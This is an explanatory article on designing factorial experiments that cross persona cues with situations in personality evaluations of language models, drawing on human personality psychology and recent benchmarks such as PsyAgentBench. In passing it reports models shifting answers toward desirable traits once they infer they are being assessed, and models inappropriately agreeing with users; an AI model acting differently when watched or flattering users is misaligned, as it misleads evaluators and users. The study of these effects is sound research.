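# Testing how persona cues and situations combine in personality evaluations of language models

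## Traits, situations and why they must be tested together

Personality evaluations of language models measure the character that a model's answers express. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and the same model can sound warm in one conversation and curt in the next, depending on its instructions and what the user wants. Researchers have mostly borrowed their measures from human psychology, in particular the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (order, reliability), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (warmth, cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood, which some psychologists score in reverse as emotional stability). In people, a trait is a general pattern of thinking, feeling and acting that stays fairly stable over time. A trait score is the number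 that a questionnaire, a judge or a behavioural task assigns to a trait. For a language model, the score describes measured behaviour, and researchers dispute whether the model has a personality in the human sense.

An experimenter can change the score in at least two ways. One is to use a persona cue, a text or other intervention that directs the model to express a particular character or trait. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, told an agent to be either outgoing, sociable and talkative or reserved, quiet and withdrawn. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, instead shifted the traits expressed by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations. The second way is to keep the persona cue fixed and change a situational factor, meaning a feature of the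 task or context such as the goal, the partner or the stakes.

### One assistant, two situations

Suppose a company instructs its assistant to be extraverted. A user chats with it about the weekend and later negotiates with it over a refund. An experimenter runs both conversations many times, with and without the instruction, and has a second language model, called the judge model, score the extraversion of the assistant's replies from 1 to 5. This makes four conditions, where each condition combines a persona cue with a setting of each situational factor. An experiment that tests such combinations has a factorial design. The averages in this example are invented.

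| | Without the cue | With the cue | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.0 | 4.6 | +1.6 |
| Negotiation | 2.8 | 3.4 | +0.6 |
| Effect of negotiating | −0.2 | −1.2 | |

The effect of the cue within a single situation is called a *simple effect*. Here the simple effects are 1.6 in the chat and 0.6 in the negotiation. The *main effect* of the cue is its average effect across the situations, (1.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.1. A developer who saw only the main effect would underestimate the cue's effect in chats and expect nearly twice its actual effect in negotiations.

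The *interaction* is the amount by which the effect of one factor changes with the level of the other:

interaction = (3.4 − 2.8) − (4.6 − 3.0) = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0

Working down the columns gives the same number. Negotiating lowers the score by 0.2 without the cue and by 1.2 with it, and −1.2 − (−0.2) = −1.0. So "the negotiation weakens the cue" and "the cue makes the assistant more sensitive to the negotiation" describe the same quantity, and the data give no reason to prefer either description. If the interaction were zero, moving from chat to negotiation would shift the score by the same amount with the cue as without it, so the situation could still affect the score.

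Testing the two factors separately takes less effort but misses the interaction between them. One would measure the cue's effect in a chat, measure the effect of negotiating on an assistant with no cue, and add the results. Based on the three conditions this requires, the extraverted negotiator should score 2.8 + 1.6 = 4.4, but it scores 3.4. The one-point difference is the interaction, and more sampling in the other three conditions would not have revealed it.

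Another weakness of the main effect is that it depends on the mix of situations. The figure of 1.1 weights chats and negotiations equally. If nine in ten conversations were chats, the average effect would be 1.5, and if nine in ten were negotiations, it would be 0.7, even though the assistant's behavior in each situation had not changed. The average can also miss an effect, because a cue that raised the score by 1.0 in one situation and lowered it by 1.0 in the other would have a main effect of zero.

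### The person-situation debate

Psychologists argued about the human version of this problem for decades. The classical assumption was that a trait shows directly in behaviour, so the more conscientious of two students acts more conscientiously in the classroom, the library and the dormitory. A situation may make everyone act more or less conscientiously, but people keep the same rank order. In the table's terms, this assumes that interactions are negligible.

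Walter Mischel's 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*, attacked the idea that people's traits show consistently in their behaviour. Part of his evidence was that questionnaire scores correlated only weakly with behaviour measured by other means. *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) quotes the passage in which Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for these correlations, which researchers kept finding to be between .20 and .30. The rest of the evidence compared behaviour across situations. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) recalls Theodore Newcomb's 1929 study, which followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp and recorded behaviour such as how much of the time each boy talked at the table. The average correlation across situations was about .14, so Newcomb could predict very little about how outgoing a boy would be elsewhere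 from how talkative he was at dinner.

Mischel objected only to broad traits described without reference to situations, but many psychologists took him to be denying that personality exists. A state licensing examination reportedly even asked which psychologist does not believe in personality and gave his name as the answer.

Defenders of traits replied that even weak correlations between single situations produce strong correlations between averages over many of them. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, if single situations have an average correlation of *r*, two averages over *k* comparable situations should correlate at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Newcomb's average correlation of .14 gives about .77 for averages over 21 situations. The same boys can therefore behave inconsistently from one situation to the next and still differ clearly from one another on average. The low correlations were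 also less damaging to the case for traits than they first seemed. Funder notes that later work raised the ceiling to .40, that the best-known demonstrations of the power of situations have effects of similar size, and that correlations in this range are enough to predict which of two outcomes will occur 65 to 70 per cent of the time.

If Mischel's challenge also applies to language models, then how several personas rank on extraversion in a chat should be a poor predictor of how they rank in a negotiation, and a questionnaire should predict either ranking only weakly.

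### If-then patterns

Averaging recovers stable differences between people by treating everything else as error. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that part of this supposed error is also a stable property of the person. They described it with if-then patterns, such as a child who turns aggressive if an adult warns them but not if another child makes a friendly approach. On their account, a person has a fairly fixed network of interpretations, expectations, feelings and goals, and different situations activate different parts of it.

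Their main evidence also came from a summer camp. Observers followed children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks, averaging 167 hours per child, and recorded how each child behaved in five kinds of situation: a peer teased or threatened the child, a peer made a friendly approach, an adult gave a warning, an adult imposed a time out, or an adult gave praise. The researchers then rescaled each behaviour against what was normal in that situation, which removes the situation's main effect (nearly any child is more aggressive when teased than when praised). They split each child's record into two sets of encounters and correlated the child's profiles from the two sets. Because a correlation ignores the child's overall level, only the interaction remains, which is the child's own way of departing from the usual pattern.

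These correlations should have averaged zero if behaviour were a trait plus noise, but they averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly or helpful talk. One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning and less so when a peer approached in a friendly way. Another was most aggressive when peers were friendly. A harder test used only the three unpleasant situations. The correlations were still .48 for verbal aggression and .45 for compliance, but those for whining and friendly talk no longer differed reliably from zero.

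In a crossed experiment on a language model, the theory predicts that each persona will have its own profile across types of situation, and that this profile will reappear when the experiment is repeated. The repetition should use new scenarios (concrete texts that each represent a type of situation). For example, a persona that turns cold when its partner criticises it should do so again when a different partner makes a different complaint.

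Such patterns may be weak. An interaction is what remains after the main effects are removed, so its estimate includes noise from every condition used to calculate it. Funder notes that interactions between persons and situations have been hard to replicate, and cites an analysis in which people's general dispositions had a stability of around .80 and their if-then patterns only about .30. Studies looking for persona-specific patterns in a model should plan for stability closer to .30.

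### Traits as distributions

In studies William Fleeson published in 2001, participants carried pocket computers for some weeks and rated several times a day, on a scale of 1 to 7, how well each of the five traits described what they were doing at that moment. This gave each person a distribution of momentary states for each trait. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) presents two results. The typical person varied more from one occasion to another than people differed from each other on average, so a single moment is weak evidence about anyone. Yet a person's average over one week correlated with their average over another at about .9, which Fleeson calls among the highest correlations in psychology. He concluded that both sides of the debate had been right, the situation side about single moments and the trait side about trends over time.

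Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite estimates that differences between people account for only 18 to 33 per cent of the variance in momentary Big Five states. *Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) extends Fleeson's description of traits as distributions of states into an explanation by adding the mechanisms that make a person react differently to different situations.

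The prediction for a model is that a persona cue moves the centre of the score distribution and leaves its width largely unchanged. Scores from the extraverted and uncued assistants should overlap, a single sample (one response in one condition) should often mislead, and averages over many scenarios should be very reproducible. However, those averages also depend on the mix of situations. Fleeson's participants lived through much the same mix each week, which surely helped their averages agree, whereas an evaluator chooses the mix. Two benchmarks could each give a perfectly repeatable average for the same persona and still disagree because one contains more scenarios involving arguments.

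A second difference helps the evaluator: the experimenter can assign a language model's situation, at least for the opening turn. People partly choose their situations, so when anxious people report more threatening days, it is hard to know whether they encounter more threats or are more likely to see situations as threatening. Bauditz and colleagues call these two processes contact and construal, and they needed both a laboratory study with standardised group sessions and a diary study with 1,596 participants to begin separating them. In the diary study, some links between people's states and their view of the situation changed size or reversed depending on the company, place or activity. In a longer conversation with a language model, the persona's replies affect what the partner does next, so the two processes mix again.

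### Activation and strength

If-then patterns and distributions do not predict which situations will bring out a trait. Two ideas from research on people at work are more specific, but they are easy to confuse because both can explain the table above.

Trait activation is the idea that a trait shows when the situation contains something relevant to it. *A personality trait-based interactionist model of job performance* (Tett and Burnett, 2003) distinguishes five job features that affect how a trait shows. Demands call for the trait, distracters draw it out where it does harm, constraints block it, releasers lift a constraint, and facilitators make the relevant cues more noticeable. In an experiment that crosses persona cues with situations, trait activation predicts interactions specific to particular pairs of traits and situations. An extraversion cue should have a large effect in small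 talk, where there is plenty of room for sociability. A conscientiousness cue should have little effect there and a much larger one in a task with deadlines.

Situation strength is a blunter idea that also goes back to Mischel, who developed it in the 1970s. A strong situation makes it clear what to do, and people do it whatever their character, while a weak one leaves room for character to affect their behaviour. *A Review and synthesis of situational strength in the organizational sciences* (Meyer, Dalal and Hermida) divides strength into constraints, consequences, clarity and consistency. *Situational Strength Interactions* (Keeler, Kong and colleagues, 2019) classifies the result as a "restricted variance" interaction. Strong situations should therefore shrink the differences between personas on every trait. For example, an extravert persona and an introvert persona should be nearly indistinguishable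 when they are told to reply only with a price and warned of a penalty for any other text.

An evaluation should test whether strong situations restrict behaviour rather than assume that they do. Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018), in *Situational Strength Theory*, observe that psychologists often treat this effect as a truism, and Li, Balliet and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting situational strength*, judged the earlier evidence for it inconclusive.

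In the invented example, the cue adds 1.6 in the chat and 0.6 in the negotiation. The negotiation may be a strong situation that suppresses persona differences in general, or it may activate this trait less because it offers few chances to be sociable. Testing one trait can't distinguish these explanations, but adding an agreeableness cue might, since a negotiation offers many chances to concede or refuse. If strength is the explanation, the agreeableness cue should also have less effect in the negotiation than in the chat, whereas if activation is the explanation, its effect should be at least as large.

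Han and colleagues collected data of roughly this kind, though they did not name the model behind their agents. An agent with a high or low trait cue either sought a refund from a seller or worked with a partner to decide which artworks to rescue from a fire. The partner never had a persona cue. In the refund dispute, agents cued for high agreeableness reached agreement in 20 per cent of dialogues and those cued for low agreeableness in none. In the rescue task, the figures were 90 and 70 per cent. The difference was 20 points in both tasks, so the interaction was zero. With the high neuroticism cue, agreement was 10 points lower than with the low cue in the dispute (0 against 10 per cent) but 60 points higher in the rescue task (90 against 30 per cent). A general weakening of all traits would not produce this pattern, so it fits activation better than strength. The evidence is weak, however.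 Every rate in the experiment is a multiple of 10 per cent, which suggests about ten dialogues per condition, so a 10-point gap would be a single dialogue. Agreement was also so rare in the dispute that a cue had little room to lower it.

### Inconsistency or adaptation

The extraverted assistant in the example scores 4.6 in the chat and 3.4 in the negotiation, an average of 4.0. Three other assistants would have the same average: one that scores 4.0 in both situations, one that is subdued in chats and exuberant in negotiations, and one whose scores vary between 3 and 5 from run to run for no identifiable reason. The assistant in the example may be behaving like a sociable person who stops joking when negotiating over money, while the one whose scores vary from run to run is unreliable. The average alone cannot distinguish between these four assistants.

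Repeating the test with new samples and new scenarios can show whether a persona's drop in score from chat to negotiation is orderly. If the drop vanishes in a second set of samples, it was noise. If it returns for the same scenario but not for other negotiations, some accident of that scenario's text probably caused it. The drop is orderly only if it recurs across new scenarios of the same type. To call it a property of the persona, one must also check that it exceeds the drop the assistant shows without any cue, which is 0.2 in the example. Mischel and Shoda's camp analysis applied both requirements to children.

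A score may also change because of how the trait is measured. Zhang and colleagues take up the psychologist Gordon Allport's point that different acts can express one trait, so agreeableness may appear as reassurance in one situation and as compromise in another. Likewise, an extravert may be chatty at a party and pushy in a negotiation, and a judge looking for chattiness would wrongly record a decline in extraversion. In a similar case from Han and colleagues, a classifier given no context separated high and low personas less well in the rescue task than in ice-breaking small talk, while a judge model given a description of the task separated them clearly in both. Both measures showed that negotiation blurred the personas, but only the classifier showed an interaction between persona and situation on the rescue task.

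Han and colleagues favour adaptation as the explanation for the shifts they observed. They argue that the shifts were coherent with the goal and mood of each task, but leave open whether they serve a function as they do in people. The claim of coherence seems fair. But the four settings differed in emotion, social goal and degree of cooperation all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these the agents were responding to.

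Even when a pattern replicates well, whether it is welcome depends on what the company deploying the assistant wants. Mischel thought that adapting closely to each situation was a sign of good functioning, and that responding the same way everywhere was a handicap. A company that wants its assistant to stop joking during a refund dispute would agree, but one that promised users a consistently cheerful character would see the same −1.0 as a fault.

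## Choosing persona cues, situations and control conditions

The assistant in the example counted as extraverted because its instructions described it that way, and as negotiating because a user wanted a refund. Each label stands for a particular text. A different sentence about extraversion, or an angrier user, might have changed all four averages, so the experimenter needs to know what each text changed besides the intended trait or situation.

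### What a persona cue should say

Most persona cues are a sentence or a paragraph at the start of the prompt. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes how Jiang and colleagues built them for GPT-3.5 in 2022. They began with a statement of the trait, such as "you are extroverted", added adjectives from psychological research (talkative, outgoing, energetic), and had the model turn the adjectives into a short portrait of a person. A portrait describes some of what an outgoing negotiator would do, which the model would otherwise have to infer from the adjectives.

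Concrete wording helps a cue carry over from one task to another. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) gave ten personas to Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120B in three text games that offered the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. A persona that "prefers learning through conversation" kept a recognisable style across the games because talking was one of the actions. A persona inclined to high-level thinking matched none of the actions and behaved differently in each game. When the researchers replaced the action words in a persona that had carried over well but kept its psychological content, its consistency across games fell by 95 per cent.

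This helps developers control a model but makes it harder for evaluators to measure a trait. A cue that mentions conversation will increase the number of conversations any instruction-following model has, whether or not the model expresses a broader trait.

Removing shared words does not fully solve the problem, because a cue can still be close to the outcome in meaning. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic survey respondents, each from 31 attributes of a real participant in the European Social Survey, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions in character. One question asked about personal responsibility for reducing climate change. It shares no important word with the attribute "caring for nature and the environment", yet how much the person valued this accounted for 62 per cent of the variation that the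 persona could predict in GPT-5-mini's answers and 54 per cent in Gemini's, compared with 25 per cent for the real participants. The same pattern recurred wherever a persona attribute was close to a question. The percentages come from a statistical decomposition, so they describe which attributes predict the answers, not how the models arrive at them.

Experimenters can keep a cue distinct from the measured outcome by describing behaviour from a different part of the trait. In a study of conformity, for example, the cue for an agreeable persona might describe someone who remembers colleagues' birthdays and forgives people who arrive late, without mentioning groups, harmony or disagreement. The cue-writing instructions in *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) forbid naming the trait and come with a list of behaviours that must not affect the judge's verdict. Such a list is worth writing for any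 trait because it makes the experimenter decide in advance what the trait does not include.

Rewording questionnaire items also has limits. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) disguised the traits behind the items, for example by turning "is talkative" into "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". They asked eight open models which trait each Big Five item measured. Disguising the items lowered the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, only from .85 to .68, so most of the traits were still recognisable.

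### Levels, intensity and wording

A low cue and an absent cue are different conditions. Telling a model to be cold and quarrelsome asks for the opposite of agreeableness, while giving it no cue leaves the assistant character that its developers trained, which has its own tendencies. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this unspecified condition as its baseline. Cues for openness and neuroticism clearly raised scores on those traits above the baseline, but cues for conscientiousness and agreeableness had smaller effects. One likely reason is that a trained assistant is already careful and pleasant. Researchers who compared only a high-agreeableness cue with no cue might therefore conclude that the cue hardly works. If they compared only high and low cues, they could not tell which cue caused the difference.

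High and low cues should also match in length, tone and everything else except the trait. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared pairs of prompts that differed in only one attribute value, such as higher or lower tolerance of risk. Matching is easy for a single attribute but harder for a paragraph of description, because each sentence in the high cue needs a counterpart in the low cue.

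Even a well-matched pair may have an effect only because of how it is phrased, so each level needs several wordings. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses five pairs of instructions per trait, each with one instruction to show the trait and one to show its opposite. It is hard to predict how much wording will matter. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), a study of simulated crowds, plain and formal paraphrases of the prompt shifted emotional responses by no more than 0.06. But Zhou and colleagues, working with open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, found that patterns of persona effects estimated under one wording predicted answers under another significantly worse than patterns re-estimated under the new wording. This held in all six pairs of models they tested. The next section covers how many wordings are enough.

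Intermediate levels show whether a trait rises gradually or jumps. The experimenter can write adverbs (slightly, very), give a number, or steer the model's internal activations by a chosen amount. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) notes that earlier work has not settled whether numbers or words are better. In its own trial of 100 personas on Claude Sonnet 4.6, numerical profiles reproduced questionnaire scores more faithfully. None of these methods guarantees equal steps. In one example from *Persona Dosing* (2026), which steers activations, Qwen3-8B's reply scored 0 for sycophancy (flattering agreement) when the requested level was 20. A single reply proves little about the method, but it is a reason to plot results against both the requested intensity and the intensity the model expressed. *Persona Dosing* also scores each reply for coherence, which helps avoid mistaking damaged text for a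 strong trait.

### Cues about the model and facts about the user

"You are a conservative" is a persona cue because it assigns a character to the model. "I am a conservative" uses the same word but is a situational factor, since it describes the model's conversation partner.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had models comment on 450 political news items with or without a description of the user's political identity, an opinion from the user, and an ideological persona for the model itself. Because an opinion can reveal the user's identity, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 900 opinions with no claims about identity and no vocabulary tied to a religion, occupation, age or place, then scanned all 900 for violations. In the five models that received personas (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B),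 the persona changed the starting stance but had limited effect on how far the user's identity or opinion then shifted it. The researchers could see this only because their prompts specified whether a label such as "conservative" described the user or the model.

Facts about a user also go out of date. In *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 scenarios in which something the user said earlier should still apply, carry over to a related task, or no longer count. For example, a preference for online-only events no longer counts once the user accepts hybrid ones. They tested whether judge models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, could tell proper from improper use of these facts. Human annotators recognised 94.4 per cent of the replies that neglected a fact they should have used, while the best reported judge recognised 63.9 per cent. An experimenter who varies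 facts about the user should therefore record in each scenario whether the fact ought to affect the answer, rather than leave the judge to infer it.

### Building the situation

Moving from a chat to a refund dispute changes the assistant's goal, but also the topic, the vocabulary and probably the user's mood. To vary only the goal, one could keep the same user with the same faulty kettle and ask the assistant either to settle the claim or to explain the returns policy.

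Wang and colleagues took this approach further than most, with three games that have the same four stages and equivalent sources of information but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a stolen diamond. The agents still talked most in the medical story, read most in the computing story and ran the most tests in the detective story. Topic therefore affects what agents do, and a comparison between goals that also changes the topic will mix the two effects.

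**Partner.** A conversation partner that replies freely reacts to the persona, so the situation can differ between personas. Fixed text keeps the situation the same for every persona, but it cannot show how a persona shapes a conversation over time. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave each of 14 models a prepared context and one prepared message, then scored a single reply for inappropriate agreement, meaning a failure to challenge a claim that needed challenging. Average rates were 34.2 per cent when the message signalled that the user was closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent when it signalled openness.

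Stakes can be varied by changing one detail, such as whether a refund is worth 5 or 5,000 euros. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, placing a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by nearly the same amount at high and medium stakes (6.99 and 6.94 percentage points, averaged over the models). The effect was larger at high stakes in some models, such as GPT-5.2, and smaller in others, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A null result like this average can also occur because the text failed to convey the stakes.

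**Emotional tone.** A scenario that contains the word "furious" may get its effect from that word. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) supplies emotional vignettes without such keywords, milder versions of many of them, and equally detailed neutral texts, so that an experimenter can separate the effect of emotion from that of vivid writing. The milder versions are milder partly because the stakes are lower, however, so an experiment that varies tone and stakes separately would need other texts. Testing several tones is better than testing one, because a persona can change the response to each tone differently. In *How Affect Propagates*, a neurotic disposition strengthened the already negative response to an alarm but turned the response to calm and joyful cues from positive to negative.

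**Earlier conversation.** A long history adds both content and length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the effects of the two with a control conversation of 32,000 tokens (word fragments) about science, mathematics and coding. It lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, while conversations that revealed a person's character raised it by 1.70 to 2.55. The effect of the user profile also varied with its distance from the message. The profile added 6.97 points when it came directly before the message, 3.87 when the technical conversation came in between, and 1.82 when a conversation with the same user did. A persona cue may fade in a similar way. Differences between a short chat and a long negotiation would then partly reflect how far back the cue appeared.

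**Awareness of the test.** *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM-2 shifted their answers toward desirable traits once they had seen enough questionnaire items to infer that someone was assessing them. An experimenter can leave this awareness uncontrolled or make it a factor with at least three levels: no mention of a test, a statement that this is a test, and a statement of what it measures.

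### When a role is a persona and when it is a situation

A role prompt such as "You are a salesperson" resembles a persona cue, but it also supplies a goal, a kind of partner and things to offer, which are features of the situation. Researchers have treated roles as part of either the persona or the situation. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style* crosses role (chat partner, salesperson or customer) with personality as a separate factor (results in a later section), and in Wang and colleagues' games the agent's job as student, support engineer or detective is part of the story. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) instead puts the role in a stable "persona core" with traits and values, and keeps temporary priorities and interpretations in a changeable "persona state".

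Whether the role belongs in the persona cue or the situation should depend on what will stay fixed when people use the system. A company with one sales assistant wants to know how that assistant treats different customers, so the role belongs in the cue. A company that gives one character several jobs should treat the job as a situational factor and use exactly the same wording for the trait cue in every job. If differences between customers and between jobs both matter, the role can be a third factor, but this adds conditions.

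Researchers need to make this decision before collecting data. The same spread of scores counts as an effect of persona in one design and of situation in the other, so a researcher who chose afterwards could make either look dominant. Roles also need to vary independently of traits. If every salesperson in the experiment is extraverted and every customer introverted, no analysis can separate the effect of the role from that of the trait. A role description can also mix the two by including a trait cue, as "a pushy salesperson" does.

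### PsyAgentBench

Many of these choices mattered in PsyAgentBench, a benchmark from Bose (2026), *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, that repeats classic psychology experiments on language models. It crosses three factors. First, the prompt either names the experiment or presents the same task as routine (the blind version). Second, the task uses either textbook content or an invented equivalent that a model is less likely to have met in training, such as matching strings of symbols instead of comparing the lengths of lines. Third, the prompt either has no persona cue or includes one sentence that describes the model as "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly" or as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others".

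This makes 12 conditions per experiment. Bose ran each condition with 8 to 12 items and 20 seeds, which set the choice and order of items. Bose released 41,904 trials from seven experiments. Most of the evidence concerns gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters. Only the conformity experiment also covered Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant judges which line matches another after several accomplices have all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the accomplices roughly a third of the time. Bose scripted five accomplices. With textbook content and no persona cue, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 0 per cent of blind trials and 83.3 per cent of named ones. With invented content, the figures were 0 and 39.2 per cent. When it conformed, the model gave the correct answer and then overrode it, so it had not simply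 misjudged the lines. Neither Llama model reached 1 per cent in any of these conditions.

In the named textbook task, the agreeable persona sentence raised conformity to 96.7 per cent in gpt-oss-120B and 46.2 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B, while the disagreeable sentence eliminated it in all three models. On invented content, the agreeable Llama 3.3 70B conformed only 3.8 per cent of the time, which suggests that it was mostly reproducing a famous result in the textbook task. A researcher who ran only the textbook task could therefore report that this model conforms about as much as people do. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the Llama models had error rates of up to 10 per cent on the symbol task even when answering alone.

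**Framing.** People tend to prefer a sure option to a gamble when a problem describes outcomes as gains, and the gamble when it describes the same outcomes as losses. The score is the share of sure choices under gains minus the share under losses, and is about 0.50 in people. For gpt-oss-120B, Bose obtained these scores:

| Task | No cue | Agreeable cue | Disagreeable cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, blind | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
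| Textbook, named | 0.62 | 0.56 | −0.32 |
| Invented, blind | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| Invented, named | 0.79 | 0.54 | −0.46 |

On textbook content, the disagreeable sentence changes the score by 0.02 in the blind task and by −0.94 in the named one, an interaction of −0.96. The sentence reverses the effect only if the prompt also names the experiment. In the blind task, the score stays near zero even though the model's behaviour changes greatly. Without a cue, the model almost always took the sure option under both descriptions, and with the disagreeable cue it did so about half the time under both. Because a difference score can hide such a change, it is safer to report the two rates behind it.

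The effect is larger on invented content, which is evidence against the model recalling a memorised statistic. The model may still have learned in general what framing experiments are supposed to show, and so produces the expected result.

**Anchoring and sunk cost.** An anchor is a number mentioned before someone makes an estimate. It had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's median estimate for general-knowledge questions, but with invented quantities the model more or less repeated it, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. Bose points out that repeating the anchor may be sensible, because the prompt contained nothing else relevant to the answer. Invented content is therefore an imperfect control for memorisation, since it removes relevant knowledge as well as familiarity. The sunk cost experiment tests whether people persist with a failing project because they have already paid for it,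 and no condition produced an effect larger than 0.02.

In the reciprocity scenario, a scripted peer either did or did not do the model a favour and then made a demanding request. The model complied 100 per cent of the time with the agreeable cue and about 0 per cent with the disagreeable cue, whether or not it had received the favour. The persona cues had saturated the outcome, leaving compliance at one end of its scale or the other, so the favour could not show any effect. (A later section covers how saturation affects tests for interactions.) A pilot run would reveal this problem, and the remedy is a milder cue or a less clear-cut choice, such as a less demanding request for the disagreeable persona.

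The last completed experiment asked the model to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, to see whether it favoured its own. When the prompt named the experiment and used the textbook groups, gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8 per cent of the time without a persona, 2.5 per cent with the agreeable cue and 1.9 per cent with the disagreeable one. Without a persona, naming the experiment raised refusals from 14.4 to 23.8 per cent for the textbook groups but lowered them from 19.4 to 10.0 per cent for groups that the prompt described as the result of a coin flip. These changes cancel out, so the main effect of naming is exactly zero, while the interaction is −18.8 points.

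These results are narrow despite the large number of trials, because each experiment used one fixed scenario per type of content. Up to 160 trials in a condition therefore test a single textbook or invented scenario, and another invented story might not enlarge the framing effect at all. Four of the five completed experiments used only gpt-oss-120B, which is not among the strongest models of December 2026. Bose used a single provider and one sampling temperature (0.7), and did not run statistical tests that account for repeated items and seeds. The largest contrasts, such as 0 against 83.3 per cent, are far too big to be sampling noise, but they show only how this model responded to these texts.

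### Controls that would settle the open questions

A persona described as "comfortable disagreeing with others" has almost been told to resist Asch's accomplices. Bose acknowledges this, treats the results as effects of two sentences rather than of agreeableness, and proposes testing cues that describe behaviour next. Cues like the one about birthdays and lateness would be suitable. If conformity still rises with such a cue, the case for a broader trait effect becomes stronger. If it does not, either the original cue worked as a direct instruction or the new cue was too weak to have an effect.

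A check that the cue worked can separate these explanations, provided it measures the trait in some other way than the main outcome does. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), which tested DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, divides the change in a trait's mean score by the range of the scale:

effect size = (mean with the cue − mean without it) / range

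The invented assistant's score rose from 3.0 to 4.6 in the chat. Dividing this rise by 4, the range of the 1-to-5 scale, gives an effect of 0.40, which is between the study's benchmarks for small (0.25) and medium (0.50). A questionnaire full of trait words is a lenient check because a model can recognise what each item measures. Rating free text from an unrelated task is a stricter check.

Situations need checking too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote messages that were each meant to apply a particular kind of pressure, such as flattery or hostility. Two judge models then identified the tactics in 210 of the messages without seeing the labels. Both judges found the intended tactic in 75.7 per cent of these messages but agreed that it was the main one in only 23.3 per cent, so a factor labelled "flattery" would have contained much besides flattery.

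Two opposite personas reduced refusals by almost the same amount, so perhaps any assigned identity would. Bose proposes testing this with a persona that consists only of a name. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) warns that a fictional character's name may activate whatever personality the model learned for that character, so several ordinary names would be safer than one famous one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a similar control when they gave the model a profile of the wrong user. It changed agreement very little, so the effect of the correct profile did not come simply from having a profile.

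The test of naming the experiment lacks a control with the wrong label. For example, the prompt could announce a study of anchoring and then present the conformity task. If gpt-oss-120B conforms as often as it does under the correct label, any mention of an experiment is enough. If it conforms only under the correct label, it is responding to the mention of conformity. Even then, it might be following the ordinary meaning of the word without recognising Asch's experiment. A prompt that describes the set-up without naming it could help to test this.

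Refusals should count as an outcome in every condition, alongside the trait score. Bose nearly missed them because the software searched for straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones, so it initially filed the refusals as unreadable answers. Refusals also limit which comparisons are possible. The favouritism score runs from −1 (everything to the other group) to 1 (everything to one's own). In the named textbook task, counting only the trials in which the model answered, it was between 0.21 and 0.25 without a persona and with the agreeable cue, and about 0.08 with the disagreeable cue. If every refusal had instead been an answer at one extreme or the other, the average would lie between about −0.07 and 0.43 without a persona, between 0.18 and 0.27 with the agreeable cue, and between 0.06 and 0.10 with the disagreeable cue. The difference between the two personas holds even in this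 worst case, but the difference between the disagreeable persona and no persona does not.

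## Arranging the conditions and deciding how many runs to make

A low cue, a wrong label for the experiment and a persona with only a name each add a condition. Every condition needs enough scenarios and samples to give a usable average, so an experimenter with a fixed budget has to decide which combinations to run and how to divide the calls (single requests to the model) among them.

### Changing one factor at a time

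The simplest plan is to start from a baseline and change one thing. Ma and Wang took this approach in *Exploring Personality Trait Change of LLM-Based AI Systems*, running their benchmark, LLMPTBench, on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 2.0 and two agent frameworks. The model answers a personality questionnaire, receives a new location, a life event or a persona prompt, and then answers the questionnaire again. This measures how far a divorce or a persona shifts the model's scores on its own, but not whether a divorce shifts an extraverted persona as much as an introverted one, because no condition combines a persona with a divorce.

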